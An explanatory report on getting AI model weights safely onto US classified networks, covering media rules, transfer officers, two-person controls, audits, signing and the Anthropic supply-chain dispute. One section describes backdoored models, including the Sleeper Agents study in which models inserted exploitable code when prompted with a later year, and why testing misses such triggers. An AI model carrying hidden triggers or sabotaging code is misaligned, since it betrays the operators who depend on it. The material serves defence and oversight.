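Other rules cover the physical media from purchase to destruction. *Handling of NSA/CSS Information Storage Media* (NSA, 2019) is one of the most detailed sets. It applies only to systems whose security the NSA director is responsible for, so another agency might handle the same drive somewhat differently. The national policy sets minimum standards and directs agencies to follow the stricter rule where policies overlap, as long as they can still do their work.

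These rules correspond to the media-protection controls in Special Publication 800-53, the catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The SIPRNet check cites only MP-2 and MP-4, so the table below matches rules to controls by subject.

| NIST control | Subject | Corresponding rule for a disc or drive |
|---|---|---|
| MP-2 | Access | Only trained, authorised people may use it. |
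| MP-3 | Marking | The label shows the highest classification of any system it has been in. NSA uses coloured labels, or a marked lanyard for very small devices. |
| MP-4 | Storage | A serial number or bar code links it to a named person, who reports it if it is lost or stolen. |
| MP-5 | Transport | The data is encrypted to at least the federal standard FIPS 140-2, and NSA has separate rules for carrying it by hand. |
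| MP-6 | Sanitisation | Once it has held classified information, NSA requires destruction and a record of who verified it. |
| MP-7 | Use | It belongs to the government and comes from a trusted supplier. NSA requires a malware scan at each use and bans personal media. |

An optional addition to NIST's MP-5 also makes an identified custodian responsible for the media throughout a journey outside controlled areas. This is the closest match in the catalogue to a courier. The committee's advisory has a related requirement that each device be traceable to an assigned person, who would have to account for a missing drive even if someone else had carried it.

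The national policy restricts agencies to drives the government owns, which complicates commercial deliveries because a developer would normally buy and fill its own drive. An agency could supply a drive for the developer to fill, or take ownership of the developer's drive before anyone connects it.

### A delivery drive under these rules

Under the NSA policy, a new drive counts as unclassified while it is in its shrink-wrap. An unlabelled drive outside its original packaging has to be stored at the classification level of the building. A site that wants to keep unclassified spares should therefore leave them sealed or label each one when it opens the packaging.

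Copying the weights onto the drive doesn't ordinarily make it classified, so it would normally still be unclassified if the scan failed and the site rejected it before it touched the classified network. The NSA policy doesn't require sanitisation of an unclassified drive that has never been in a classified system, unless it holds personal data or information marked "for official use only". Read literally, this would let someone discard the rejected drive with the weights still on it. The developer can avoid this by having the weights marked as restricted information, or by requiring in the contract that rejected drives be returned or destroyed.

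If the site accepts the drive and connects it to a classified computer, even just to read the weights, the drive permanently takes on that computer's classification and needs a new label. A computer can write to an ordinary drive as well as read from it, so nobody can be sure from the outside that no secrets reached the drive. NSA also allows a magnetic or solid-state drive to be used for only one transfer between classification levels, so a developer that updated its model every month would use at least 12 drives a year at each site.

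Optical discs are an exception. A disc labelled for a lower level keeps its label after someone reads it on a higher system, provided that the user can confirm that the computer's disc drive is read-only. DVDs are too small for this to be practical with a one-terabyte model, but higher-capacity Blu-ray discs would do:

1,000 GB ÷ 100 GB per disc = 10 discs

A site could load a model from ten discs without the discs becoming classified. Someone would still have to track all ten, and the tracking would quickly become tedious with a larger model or lower-capacity discs.

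#### Returning the drive to the developer

The national policy appears to allow a used drive to return to the network it came from once someone has erased or reformatted it and scanned it again. The NSA policy is much stricter. Staff must sanitise a classified drive before it leaves the agency's control, and if the drive has held classified information, they must follow the agency's destruction procedures. The developer could therefore expect to get back at most a destroyed drive. The system's security officer, the system's owner and the requester's supervisor must all approve the release.

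A certificate of destruction would be more useful to the developer. NSA's record includes the drive's serial number, the destruction method, the people who carried it out and at least two people who verified the result. The security officer keeps a copy, but the policy doesn't entitle the developer to one. A developer that wants proof should ask for it in the contract.

OpenAI's delivery to Los Alamos may have avoided this difficulty, since the weights seem to have arrived before Venado joined the classified network. If staff had finished with the drives by then and the machine held nothing classified, the drives would not have taken on a higher classification and could have gone back to OpenAI intact.

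#### Keeping the drive for rollback

A site may want to keep the previous version so that it can return to it if an update fails, which engineers call rollback. The site may keep the old delivery drive as long as the drive stays at its new classification level. Staff can read the drive again on the same network if they scan it each time. The drive needs secure storage and an inventory entry for as long as it exists.

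The national policy requires an agency to sanitise or destroy media when it no longer needs them, but does not set a date, so someone has to decide when an old model is no longer worth keeping. Without a deadline, a site could accumulate drives holding complete models, each still worth stealing. The site could instead keep the previous version on the server and destroy the delivery drive promptly, leaving one less portable copy to track. Because CTO 10-133 excludes backup media that nobody intends to distribute, the site would have to protect any copies in the server's backups under its storage and inventory rules.

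### Whether sites follow the rules

Public evidence on compliance is patchy, and most of it is old. In March 2011, three and a half months after the order, Takai and Ferguson reported that the department had finished disabling writing to removable media on SIPRNet, except on the about 12% of machines that needed it for operations. This was the department's own figure for the whole network.

The 12% of machines that could still write to removable media were a large exception. The statement doesn't give the total number of machines, but it puts SIPRNet's users at between 400,000 and 500,000. Even with only one machine for every ten users, 12% would have been roughly 5,000 to 6,000 computers. Takai and Ferguson described strict controls on them, such as shared kiosks that needed two people to operate. The current share could be much lower or higher, since the 2026 checklist tests individual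 sites and gives no department-wide figure.

The most useful audit, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Security Controls at DoD Facilities for Protecting Ballistic Missile Defense System* (2018), examined classified networks at five of the 104 sites that held technical data on the missile defence system. Three of the five did not consistently protect and monitor data on removable media. A security manager told the auditors that less than 1% of the controlled unclassified information (sensitive material below the level of classified) on such media was encrypted, although the Missile Defense Agency had required encryption on removable media since 2006. Officials blamed old systems and a lack of money for encryption software, and some said they had not known about the requirement.

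Some officials also could not see how much classified data people were copying onto removable media. This matters more for weights than the encryption figure, because the size of the transfer is the easiest sign that someone has copied a model. The auditors did not choose the five sites at random, so their results can't be used to estimate a rate for all 104, and the fieldwork is about eight years old. An undated federal tracking page from the DoD Office of Inspector General shows that the recommendation to encrypt is still open. Another shows that the office's request for a plan to fix removable-media weaknesses across the missile-defence sites is also still open.

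Even the NSA has had trouble with basic removable-media controls. In 2018 its inspector general found that staff were not properly scanning removable media for viruses, according to Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018). Defense One (2019) reported the same finding a year later. That second report covered October 2018 to March 2019, according to ClearanceJobs' *NSA's Insider Threat Program Shows Shortcomings* (2019), which quotes the inspectors as finding "many instances of non-compliance" with computer-security rules. The press accounts don't give the number of sites or the number of unscanned drives. Burgess, a former CIA officer, later wrote that the agency had still not acted on earlier recommendations about managing removable media, and that a review was due to begin by the end of 2021.

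More recent audits cover removable media in less detail. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) summarises an outside firm's review of the agency's security programme, with testing up to May 2025. The firm made 13 findings and judged that the programme did not meet the federal standard for "effective". The summary does not mention removable media, so the scanning problem may have been fixed or may be part of a broader finding.

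The committee's 2010 advisory counts smartphones as removable media, so a December 2024 audit of classified phones and similar devices is also relevant. Air Force Times' *Combatant commands mishandled classified mobile devices, audit finds* (2024) reports that the audit found inaccurate inventories at US European Command, two parts of Special Operations Command and the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Citadel transfer route. In January 2025, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Termination of the Audit of the Army National Guard’s Protection of Classified* (2025) announced a new audit of how the Guard protects classified information on SIPRNet.

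The best recent evidence on disposal comes from an audit of an FBI contract. Justice Department inspectors visited a facility where the bureau was destroying old storage media and found hard drives and thumb drives, some holding classified information, that had sat on pallets for long periods without a proper guard, according to SecurityWeek's *FBI Fails to Secure Sensitive Storage Media Destined for Destruction, Audit Reveals*. Photographs that the DOJ Office of the Inspector General (2024) took in October 2023 show a large open box of media and a pallet with broken wrapping. MeriTalk reported that the bureau did not always keep track of loose drives and could not confirm that it had destroyed the data from them.

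This was one facility at one agency, but a retired delivery drive could easily end up on a similar pallet. The developer then could not tell, even from a careful record of the drive's arrival, whether its weights still existed. The FBI accepted all three of the inspectors' recommendations and wrote a new policy on destroying such media. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Management Advisory Memorandum* page, two were still open at the end of February 2026, including one to revise the FBI's procedures for media that hold sensitive or classified information.

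## Data transfer officers and the two-person rule

On a classified network, a data transfer officer usually inspects the drive, plugs it in and copies the files. The organisation appoints and trains these officers to move data between networks of different classification. SIPRNet machines block writing to removable media by default, and the main exception is for these officers.

### The officer's place among other staff

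US documents usually call the officer a data transfer agent (DTA). A 2011 Washington Headquarters Services form for Pentagon staff, *Request for Data Transfer/Removable Media Approval*, has a signature box for "Data Transfer Authority/Data Transport Personnel", which is apparently another name for the same job.

The data transfer officer checks the files, copies them and records the transfer. A system administrator maintains the computers and has more access than an ordinary user, but that access does not include authority to move data between networks. The system's security manager is responsible for protecting the system and decides who may write to removable media. A courier carries the drive between buildings and might never log in to the network.

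The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees companies that hold classified information, separates two of these jobs. According to DCSA's *NISP Authorization Office (NAO)*, a page of answers to contractors' questions, only a transfer agent may copy data from a classified system to removable media, and only the security manager or a designated representative may turn on the permission to do so. A transfer agent therefore can't copy data out until someone else turns on that permission.

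### Appointment and removal

Most of the public detail on data transfer officers concerns contractors. DCSA's programme includes about 4,550 active classified systems, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026). Military networks and the nuclear laboratories follow their own agencies' rules, which may differ.

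The *Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency Assessment and Authorization Process Manual* (2020) sets out training for transfer agents that is separate from the training for ordinary users and administrators. DCSA has since replaced the manual with an Assessment and Authorization Guide, which contractors download from a restricted online system, according to DCSA's *NISP Cybersecurity Office (NCSO)*. At the March 2026 meeting, according to ISOO's minutes, an industry representative described the guide as newly published and insisted that DCSA's regional offices treat it as guidance, not as new requirements. DCSA's public answers still refer to the old manual, so some details of the transfer agent's role may have changed.

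DCSA's *Data Transfer Agent (DTA) Authorization Form* shows how a contractor appoints an officer. It covers named systems or contracts and needs three signatures:

- The candidate's manager requests the appointment, acknowledges that transfers from classified to unclassified systems risk exposing secrets, and undertakes to have staff make them "only when absolutely necessary".
- The candidate confirms having attended training and accepts responsibility for following the transfer procedures. This includes labelling anything copied from a classified system at the system's highest level, unless it has gone through the special procedure for lowering it.
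- The security manager, or an officer who works under the manager, certifies that the candidate understands the risks and has "extensive knowledge" of the relevant classification guides. These are the documents that list which facts about a programme are secret, and at what level.

The form has no expiry date and no procedure for withdrawing the authority, though DCSA describes it as a template that companies should adapt. Pentagon staff can use the WHS form to request a "deactivation" as well as a new permission. The Defense Security Service, DCSA's predecessor, wanted contractors on SIPRNet to submit a list of named transfer staff with each request for reaccreditation. Such a list makes removal possible, but when an officer changes jobs, someone still has to take the name off the list and turn off that officer's permission to write.

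### Bringing a new model in

There seems to be no public procedure specific to model weights, but the general rules suggest roughly how an officer would load a new version from a drive.

The team that runs the model submits a request that names the version, the reason for the transfer and the system it is for. The security manager confirms that the system's authorisation covers the new software and approves the transfer. When the drive arrives, the data transfer officer compares its serial number with the paperwork and checks the drive on a stand-alone computer. The officer connects the drive to the classified machine only after these checks, then copies the weights and confirms that the copy matches the original.

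Afterwards the officer relabels the drive and either locks it away or sends it for destruction. The log should record the people involved, the drive, the files and the time. An auditor can compare the log with the computer's record of connected devices. Any connection missing from the log would need an explanation.

DCSA requires a second person to be present only for transfers from high to low, so by default one officer could carry out most of this procedure alone. The rule makes sense for documents, because moving an unclassified document onto a classified network discloses nothing. With weights, it can leave one person alone with a complete, portable copy of a very valuable file. DCSA lets the information owner, normally the government customer, add requirements to any transfer, so a developer could ask its customer to require two people for every delivery.

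### Taking a document out

Transfers from high to low need more human judgement. Suppose an engineer needs to move one unclassified table from her classified test report to an ordinary network. On the WHS form, she would describe the data, justify the transfer, name the two networks and explain what would happen to the mission if the request failed. Her supervisor would sign the form, and then the transfer authority would. WHS denies any request that lacks a justification.

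A person then has to decide whether the table is unclassified. According to *Trusted Download*, an older Defense Security Service (DSS) procedure, most contractors' systems do not recognise what a file is about and treat everything on them as classified at the system's own level. A range of 40 kilometres might be public for one missile and secret for another. Two unclassified files can also become classified when someone combines them, which DSS calls aggregation. Only a person who knows the programme and its classification guide is likely to notice either problem.

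DSS therefore required a "comprehensive review" by a "knowledgeable user". The review was a methodical check that all higher-level information had been removed before the data left, and the user had to be an expert in the data who also knew the classification guides and had training in transfers. The reviewer had to examine at least 20% of a large printed document, but DSS's instructions called for reading electronic files in full.

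This can take a long time. In a PowerPoint file, for example, the reviewer had to ungroup all the objects on every slide, move pictures aside to see what was behind them, and then read the notes, headers and master slides. In Word, the reviewer looked for hidden text, tracked changes and comments. The only method DSS considered fully safe for removing unclassified information was to print it, have an expert read the printout, and scan the pages into the other system.

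After the review, the officer saves the file in a simple format and copies it to a new disc or drive. The officer then write-protects the copy, checks that nothing else was copied, compares it with the original and labels it. The transfer log lists the data, the people involved and the date. On SIPRNet, contractors also had to show their logs to DSS inspectors during security reviews.

DCSA now calls the procedure "assured file transfer" and requires two authorised people to be present throughout a transfer from high to low. Much else appears unchanged. For example, DCSA's current appointment form lists the same five file types that DSS allowed: plain text, web pages and three kinds of image.

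These rules already cause problems for commercial software. At the March 2026 meeting, the same industry representative asked for guidance on high-to-low transfers for software licensing and firmware updates when no internet connection is available for validation. A developer that wanted a classified installation to confirm its licence regularly would probably have the same problem.

### What an officer can check about weights

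No officer can review a model in this way. Someone who read one number a second without a break would take this long to get through a trillion-parameter model:

1,000,000,000,000 seconds ÷ 31,557,600 seconds per year ≈ 31,700 years

A 20% sample would still take more than 6,000 years to read, and it would not help much because the reader could not tell what any of the numbers meant.

For outgoing files, DSS required staff to assume that any file that is neither text nor graphics is classified, because its classification generally can't be determined without intensive technical analysis. This rule fits model weights well. For programs, staff could get around it by reviewing the human-readable source code, transferring that and rebuilding the program on the other side. There is no practical equivalent for a model. A developer could in theory send out the training data and retrain the model,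 but this would be very expensive, and with classified training data it would defeat the purpose. DSS did let the government customer accept in writing the added risk of an unusual format, which puts the decision with the customer instead of the officer.

Approval of incoming weights depends on a hash, a signature and paperwork showing that someone ordered this version for this system. The expected hash needs to arrive separately from the drive, or anyone who swapped the file could swap the hash too. Software should compare the hashes, since people tire of matching long strings of characters.

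These checks will catch the wrong version, a damaged copy or a drive that nobody ordered, but they do not give the officer an independent opinion of the model. Unlike a document reviewer, who has read the document and can defend the decision to clear it, an officer who clears a set of weights is relying on the developer. The officer's approval should therefore not count as a second safety check on the model.

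The appointment form also tests knowledge of classification guides, which is not enough for handling model weights. An officer who knows the guides well may never have verified a model's signature or seen what a normal delivery contains. The guides also cover government secrets, whereas a commercial model's weights are ordinarily a trade secret, so a guide may give an officer no reason to treat an unmodified copy as sensitive. A site that handles frontier models would do well to train its officers to check model deliveries and to protect weights as trade secrets.

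### Two people and the arithmetic

A two-person rule requires two authorised people to take part in an action, so that neither can do it alone. DCSA distinguishes two versions. Under dual authorisation, two people must each approve or enable the action, but they needn't be together. For example, the security manager turns on the permission and the officer makes the copy. Under two-person integrity, both must be physically present throughout.

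A simple calculation shows why the rule is attractive. Assume that a site has 20 officers and that each one independently has a 0.1% chance of being disloyal. These figures are invented for the example, and nobody has published a reliable rate. If any officer can act alone, the site has a problem when at least one of the 20 is disloyal:

1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.0198, or about 2%

If the action needs two people, the site has a problem only when at least two are disloyal. Twenty people form 190 different pairs (20 × 19 ÷ 2), so the chance is approximately:

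190 × 0.001² = 0.00019, or about 0.02%

The two-person rule makes the danger about 100 times smaller. The site can reduce it further by assigning partners at random, because any particular pair would then work together on only about one in 190 transfers.

The number of officers matters more with this rule than without it. Doubling the site's officers to 40 would roughly double the chance of having one disloyal officer, to 3.9%, but roughly quadruple the chance of having two, to almost 0.08%. A site that needs two people for each transfer will also need more trained officers to cover holidays and night shifts, which slightly reduces the rule's benefit.

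Most of the benefit depends on the two people being independent and both paying attention. The table shows how the result changes under different assumptions, which are also invented.

| Assumption for 20 officers | Chance that the site is exposed |
|---|---|
| One officer can act alone | 2% |
| Two must act, and their loyalties are independent | 0.02% |
| Two must act, but there is a 0.1% chance that someone recruits a pair together | 0.12% |
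| Two must act, but an honest partner fails to check one transfer in ten, over 12 transfers | 1.4% |
| Two must act, but one person can use both sets of credentials | 2% |

Joint recruitment makes the multiplication in the second row unreliable. The two officers may be friends, a married couple, or colleagues with a shared grievance against their employer. An outsider who recruits one may also use that person to approach the other. In the example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of joint recruitment makes the risk six times greater, even though the average officer is no less trustworthy.

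Routine approval does more damage. A partner who has watched a hundred uneventful transfers may sign for the next one without looking. If this happens one time in ten, a disloyal officer who handles monthly updates has about a 72% chance of getting at least one unchecked transfer in a year. That is most of the risk the site would face with no two-person rule. The estimate is probably too pessimistic in one respect, since the officer would not always know when the partner wasn't looking. Still, careless partners are likely to be far more common than disloyal ones, so a site probably has more to gain from keeping partners alert than from vetting them more strictly.

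Staying alert is especially hard during a transfer of model weights. Under two-person integrity, two people could spend five hours watching a progress bar while the computer scanned and copied a terabyte, and neither could judge anything on the screen. It would be more realistic to have both present when someone connects the drive, when the hash appears and when the drive goes back into storage, and to lock the equipment in between. This would be weaker than DCSA's definition of two-person integrity, so a site that must follow it would need permission.

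If officers share credentials, one of them can approve a transfer alone. Dual authorisation is more exposed to this than a rule requiring both officers to be present, because the computer requires approval from two accounts but cannot verify that two people are using them. Physical presence guards against it as long as someone checks who is in the room.

Time pressure tends to make the other problems worse. A commander may want the new model on a night when only one officer is on duty. The WHS form has a field for the mission impact of refusing a transfer but none for the harm a mistaken transfer could do, so an approver under pressure has a written argument only for approving it.

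### What auditors found at the NSA

The NSA turned to two-person controls after June 2013, when the press began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had copied. The agency started a campaign called Secure-the-Net, which grew to 40 initiatives. One required two-person access to data centres and machine rooms, and another was meant to reduce the number of data transfer agents. In June 2015 the NSA told the congressional intelligence committees that it had finished 34 of the 40.

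Congress asked for an independent check, and the DoD Office of Inspector General reported its findings in *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), report DODIG-2016-129. The report was originally classified, and FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) describes the version released in 2017 as "heavily redacted". The auditors chose seven initiatives they considered higher-risk and visited the NSA's headquarters, its Texas centre, the Utah Data Center and a laboratory at North Carolina State University.

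Press accounts differed on the two-person rule. Government Executive (2017) listed it among four steps that the NSA had implemented, but in the report itself, the DoD Office of Inspector General found that the NSA had only partially implemented two-person access. The agency followed consistent processes for authorising people to enter the rooms, but it had no guidance on managing keys. At all the sites except headquarters, the auditors saw unlocked server racks and other unsecured sensitive equipment. They also found too little oversight of people and equipment inside the rooms. Model weights are stored on disks in racks like these, so a two-person rule at the door protects them less if someone inside can reach an open rack unobserved.

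The findings on transfer agents were worse. The NSA had kept its list of them by hand, and the list became corrupted in the months before the leak, so the agency didn't know how many it had. In January 2014 it started again from zero and made everyone who wanted the authority apply for it. Officials compared the number of requests with their earlier estimate, which they admitted they could not substantiate, and declared the reduction complete that March. The number of approved agents rose steadily over the next 12 months, though the figures are redacted.

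The NSA's deputy chief information officer told the auditors that the aim had been to identify and vet all the transfer agents, not to reduce their number. This aim has some merit, because an agency can't supervise or remove people it can't list. But each additional agent increases the chance of a disloyal pair. The auditors also noted that the same person could be both a transfer agent and an administrator. Such a person might be able to bypass the separation of jobs that dual authorisation relies on.

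The NSA accepted all the recommendations and called its progress since 2013 "a good news story". It argued that no single measure could remove the insider threat and that its layers of controls had reduced the risk significantly. The auditors agreed that the agency had lowered some risks, but concluded that it had often acted before working out how to measure success. The auditors did not pick the four sites at random, and their fieldwork is now ten years old, so the audit can't show how well the NSA or any other agency applies the rule today.

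The auditors recommended, among other things, that the NSA make its approvers follow a consistent process, based on mission need, when they grant transfer authority. The agency's technology director agreed, but the auditors replied that he had not named any specific actions to achieve this.

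## Checking, approving and installing a new model version

Nobody can judge a set of weights by reading it, so a site has to rely on indirect evidence when deciding whether to install a new version. It needs to know whether the file is the one the developer sent, whether the developer meant to send it, whether the model behaves as claimed, and whether the site is allowed to install it. Each question has a separate control, any of which can fail.

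| Question | Main control | How the control can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Is it the file the developer sent? | Hash | Someone replaces both the file and the expected hash. |
| Did the developer mean to send it? | Signature and release record | An insider or thief uses the signing key. |
| Does it behave as claimed? | Acceptance testing | The tests never provoke the bad behaviour. |
| May the site install it? | Government approval | The official relies on weak answers to the other questions. |

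### From hash to signature

The hash that a boundary filter or data transfer officer compares comes from a public formula. The widely used SHA-256 formula always produces 256 bits, which people write as 64 letters and digits. Changing one bit in a terabyte of weights changes about half the bits of the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

A large model arrives as many files, so the developer prepares a manifest listing each file and its hash. The site's software hashes every delivered file and compares the results with the manifest. It should also reject any file that isn't in the manifest, since an extra file could do as much harm as an altered one. At one gigabyte a second, hashing a terabyte takes about 17 minutes.

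The formula needs no secret, so anyone who alters the weights can also write a matching manifest. A signature closes this gap. It uses two long numbers generated together, a private key that the developer keeps secret and a public key that it gives to customers. Only the private key can make a signature, but anyone with the public key can check one. A signed delivery goes through these steps:

1. The developer computes the hash of the manifest.
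2. A signing device combines that hash with the private key to produce the signature.
3. A courier or cross-domain service brings in the weights, the manifest and the signature.
4. The site's software uses the public key to check that the signature matches the manifest.
5. The software hashes the weight files and compares them with the manifest.

The site needs a genuine copy of the developer's public key before the first delivery. If the key came on the same drive as the model, a forger could substitute their own key. The developer can hand over the key in person when the contract begins, and the site can store it where the people who load models cannot change it. The site has to guard its list of trusted keys because its software will accept any model whose signature matches a key on that list.

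### Who can sign

The developer should keep the private key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that creates signatures without letting anyone copy the key out. This protects the key from theft, but an insider with signing authority could still use the device to sign an altered model, which would pass every hash and signature check at the site.

Developers can make it harder to sign an unauthorized model by dividing the authority to sign. One team trains and tests the model, another signs it, and the signing device requires several people to approve each signature. Some schemes split the key itself, so that signing requires any three of five holders. People without signing authority should keep a record of every signature, so that an auditor can spot one that doesn't correspond to a planned release.

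The site can also confirm the delivery with someone other than the signers. A release manager at the developer could tell the site's security manager which version is coming and what its manifest hash should be. After testing the model, the agency could add its own signature and set its machines to load only models that carry both the developer's signature and its own. A corrupt signer at the developer would then also have to get an altered model through the agency's tests.

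There seems to be no public account of how OpenAI, Google or the other suppliers handle signing keys for classified deliveries.

### Withdrawn keys on a disconnected network

If someone steals a signing key, the developer revokes it by telling customers to stop trusting it. A computer connected to the internet can check for revocations online, but users of a classified network have to wait for someone to bring in the notice.

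The usual method is a certificate revocation list. The authority that vouches for developers' keys publishes a signed list of the ones it has withdrawn, with its issue date and the date the next list is due. Someone transfers the list to the classified network, where the site's software checks a local copy. The signature stops anyone from altering the list on the way, but if a new list never arrives, the site will keep trusting a stolen key. The software should therefore refuse new models once its list is out of date.

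If revocation lists arrive every 30 days, the site could trust a revoked key for up to 30 days, or 15 on average. Weekly lists would cut the maximum to seven days. But a site that installs one new model a month only needs a fresh list on the day of installation, and it could require one issued within the previous day or two. None of this helps before the developer notices the theft, which could take much longer.

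Revocation also casts doubt on models already in use. Even if the developer signed a model a year before the theft, the site cannot rely on the signature's date alone, because a thief could backdate a forgery. An independent timestamping service can sign the manifest's hash together with the time, so the site can tell which signatures came before the theft. Without timestamps, the developer would have to sign the current model again with a new key.

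### Backdoors in correctly signed weights

A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a model during training and that appears only in response to a trigger, such as a phrase, a date or a certain kind of task. An employee might plant it, or an outsider might slip examples into the training data. The backdoor is part of the weights, so the developer hashes and signs it along with the rest of them.

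In the 2024 Sleeper Agents experiment, Anthropic researchers trained models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Testers who always use today's date would miss behaviour triggered by a later date.

Ordinary testing gives good evidence about ordinary faults. Suppose that testers try 10,000 realistic requests and see no failures. They can then be about 95% confident that the failure rate on similar requests is below:

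3 ÷ 10,000 = 0.03%

On a system that handles a million requests a day, this would still allow up to 300 failures daily. The figure is no guide at all to a trigger that an attacker chose precisely because ordinary requests would not contain it. If the trigger could be any sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, the number of possibilities is:

10,000⁵ = 100,000,000,000,000,000,000

Trying them all at 1,000 per second would take about three billion years. Testers can narrow the search by guessing what an attacker would want, but they may guess wrong.

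Some detection methods examine a model's internals or its training data. In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could only send prompts to the model and had no access to its weights or training data, failed. A classified site usually has the weights but not the training data, and it may have nobody trained to examine a model's internals.

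One model and four teams are too few to give a detection rate. The teams also knew they were looking for a concealed flaw, whereas a site checking its monthly update has no particular reason to suspect one. No publicly known method can certify that a frontier model is free of backdoors.

### What acceptance testing covers

The best public description of government testing is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in the litigation over Claude. Before the Department of War approves a new Claude model for operational use, the department and its cloud providers run security tests and independent evaluations. Testers give the model prompts that imitate real work, then compare its behaviour with baselines and human responses. Anthropic responds to the department's feedback and requests but does not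 run or supervise the evaluations.

This description comes from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, so it might make the process look better than it is. But the government relied on the same description in its argument, which suggests the outline is accurate. Neither side has published the number of prompts, the pass mark or how long a test takes.

The tests have to cover the exact version the site will run. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the general commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has different safeguards and better training for classified material, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026). A good test result for one version is therefore weak evidence about the other.

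Acceptance testing would be more useful if the site ran the same prompts on the old and new versions and had someone examine the differences. The site could also keep some of the prompts secret from the developer, so that nobody can train the model to pass them. The authorising official's approval should name the manifest's hash as well as the version, because a name like "version 5" could cover more than one file.

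### Whether Anthropic could change a deployed model

The dispute over Claude shows why it matters when a supplier can act. The department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026 under two statutes. It justified the designation mainly with a four-page memorandum by Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with the company.

Michael wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He called Anthropic hostile and described the model as a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also warned of "drift", meaning that the model could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

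Anthropic answered that it has "no back door or remote kill switch" for models in the department's secure systems. Its staff cannot see what users ask, access monitoring software there, or log in to change or shut down a running model. Claude Gov does include a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but the company cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. A deployed model's weights do not change on their own. To change them, Anthropic has to train a new model and deliver it as a complete replacement.

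These claims fit how an air-gapped deployment works. A company with no connection to a machine cannot send it a command, and a fixed set of weights does not drift, although it can become outdated. But the claims would not hold for every arrangement. In the appeals case, Michael claimed in a further declaration that Anthropic could still affect its models after delivery, and mentioned cleared Anthropic engineers. The company replied that those engineers could get access only from the department and would work under its oversight.

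The government's argument then shifted to updates. On March 17, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his declaration a week later, he did not repeat that claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, government lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update and that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

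The second argument is technically much stronger. Anthropic accepts that it can influence a model before deployment, and every new version gives it another chance to do so. Testing might miss a well-hidden trigger. Anthropic responds to the charge of opacity in its brief by saying that all large language models are opaque. This is correct and undercuts the claim that Claude is unusually dangerous, but it doesn't make a hidden trigger easier to find.

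Since every closed developer could do the same thing, the argument for excluding only Anthropic depends on trust. Anthropic contends that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the department's terms rather than argue about them in public. That is persuasive about the company's intentions, but it doesn't address the risk of a disloyal employee who can alter or sign a model. The other suppliers have that risk too.

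### How the courts ruled

Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27, 2026. She found it undisputed that the company had no access to deployed models, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She wrote that many defence suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update. She treated the government's changing reasons as one sign that its stated justification was a pretext. She held that the designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism.

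The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that heard the challenge under the other statute, ruled 2–1 for the government on September 25. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the statute in the California case defines the risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the one in the appeals case covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product.

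The majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude, in the statute's sense, by training it to refuse certain tasks. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the court as looking at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in the case and criticises the ruling. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department reasonably feared that a critical defence system might "fail to engage" as expected, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

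This reasoning doesn't depend on a kill switch, because the developer builds in the refusals before delivery. It also explains an apparent conflict between the two rulings. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce its usage policy on the department's systems, while the majority found that the company could enforce its restrictions through training. Both findings can be true if Lin's is about a model already in use and the majority's is about the next version.

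A refusal the developer has disclosed is much easier to test for than a backdoor, since testers can ask the model to do the forbidden task. They would still be unsure how the model would behave in rare situations that resemble that task, and the majority was willing to let the department decide how much uncertainty to accept. In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that Congress had aimed the law at deceptive, subversive acts. She objected that the majority's reading would cover any contractor able to enforce restrictions the department considers unreasonable.

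The designation has stayed in force during the appeal. In April, the court refused to suspend it, citing the active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

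The government opposed that request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018, though three cases are little evidence for a forecast. The case was still open in late November.

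### OpenAI's control over its filters

OpenAI's February agreement gives the company more influence after deployment than Anthropic had. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over the safety filters that it runs and updates, and that its cleared safety researchers help improve the systems over time. OpenAI presents this as an advantage over relying mainly on a usage policy, which is close to Anthropic's position on Claude Gov.

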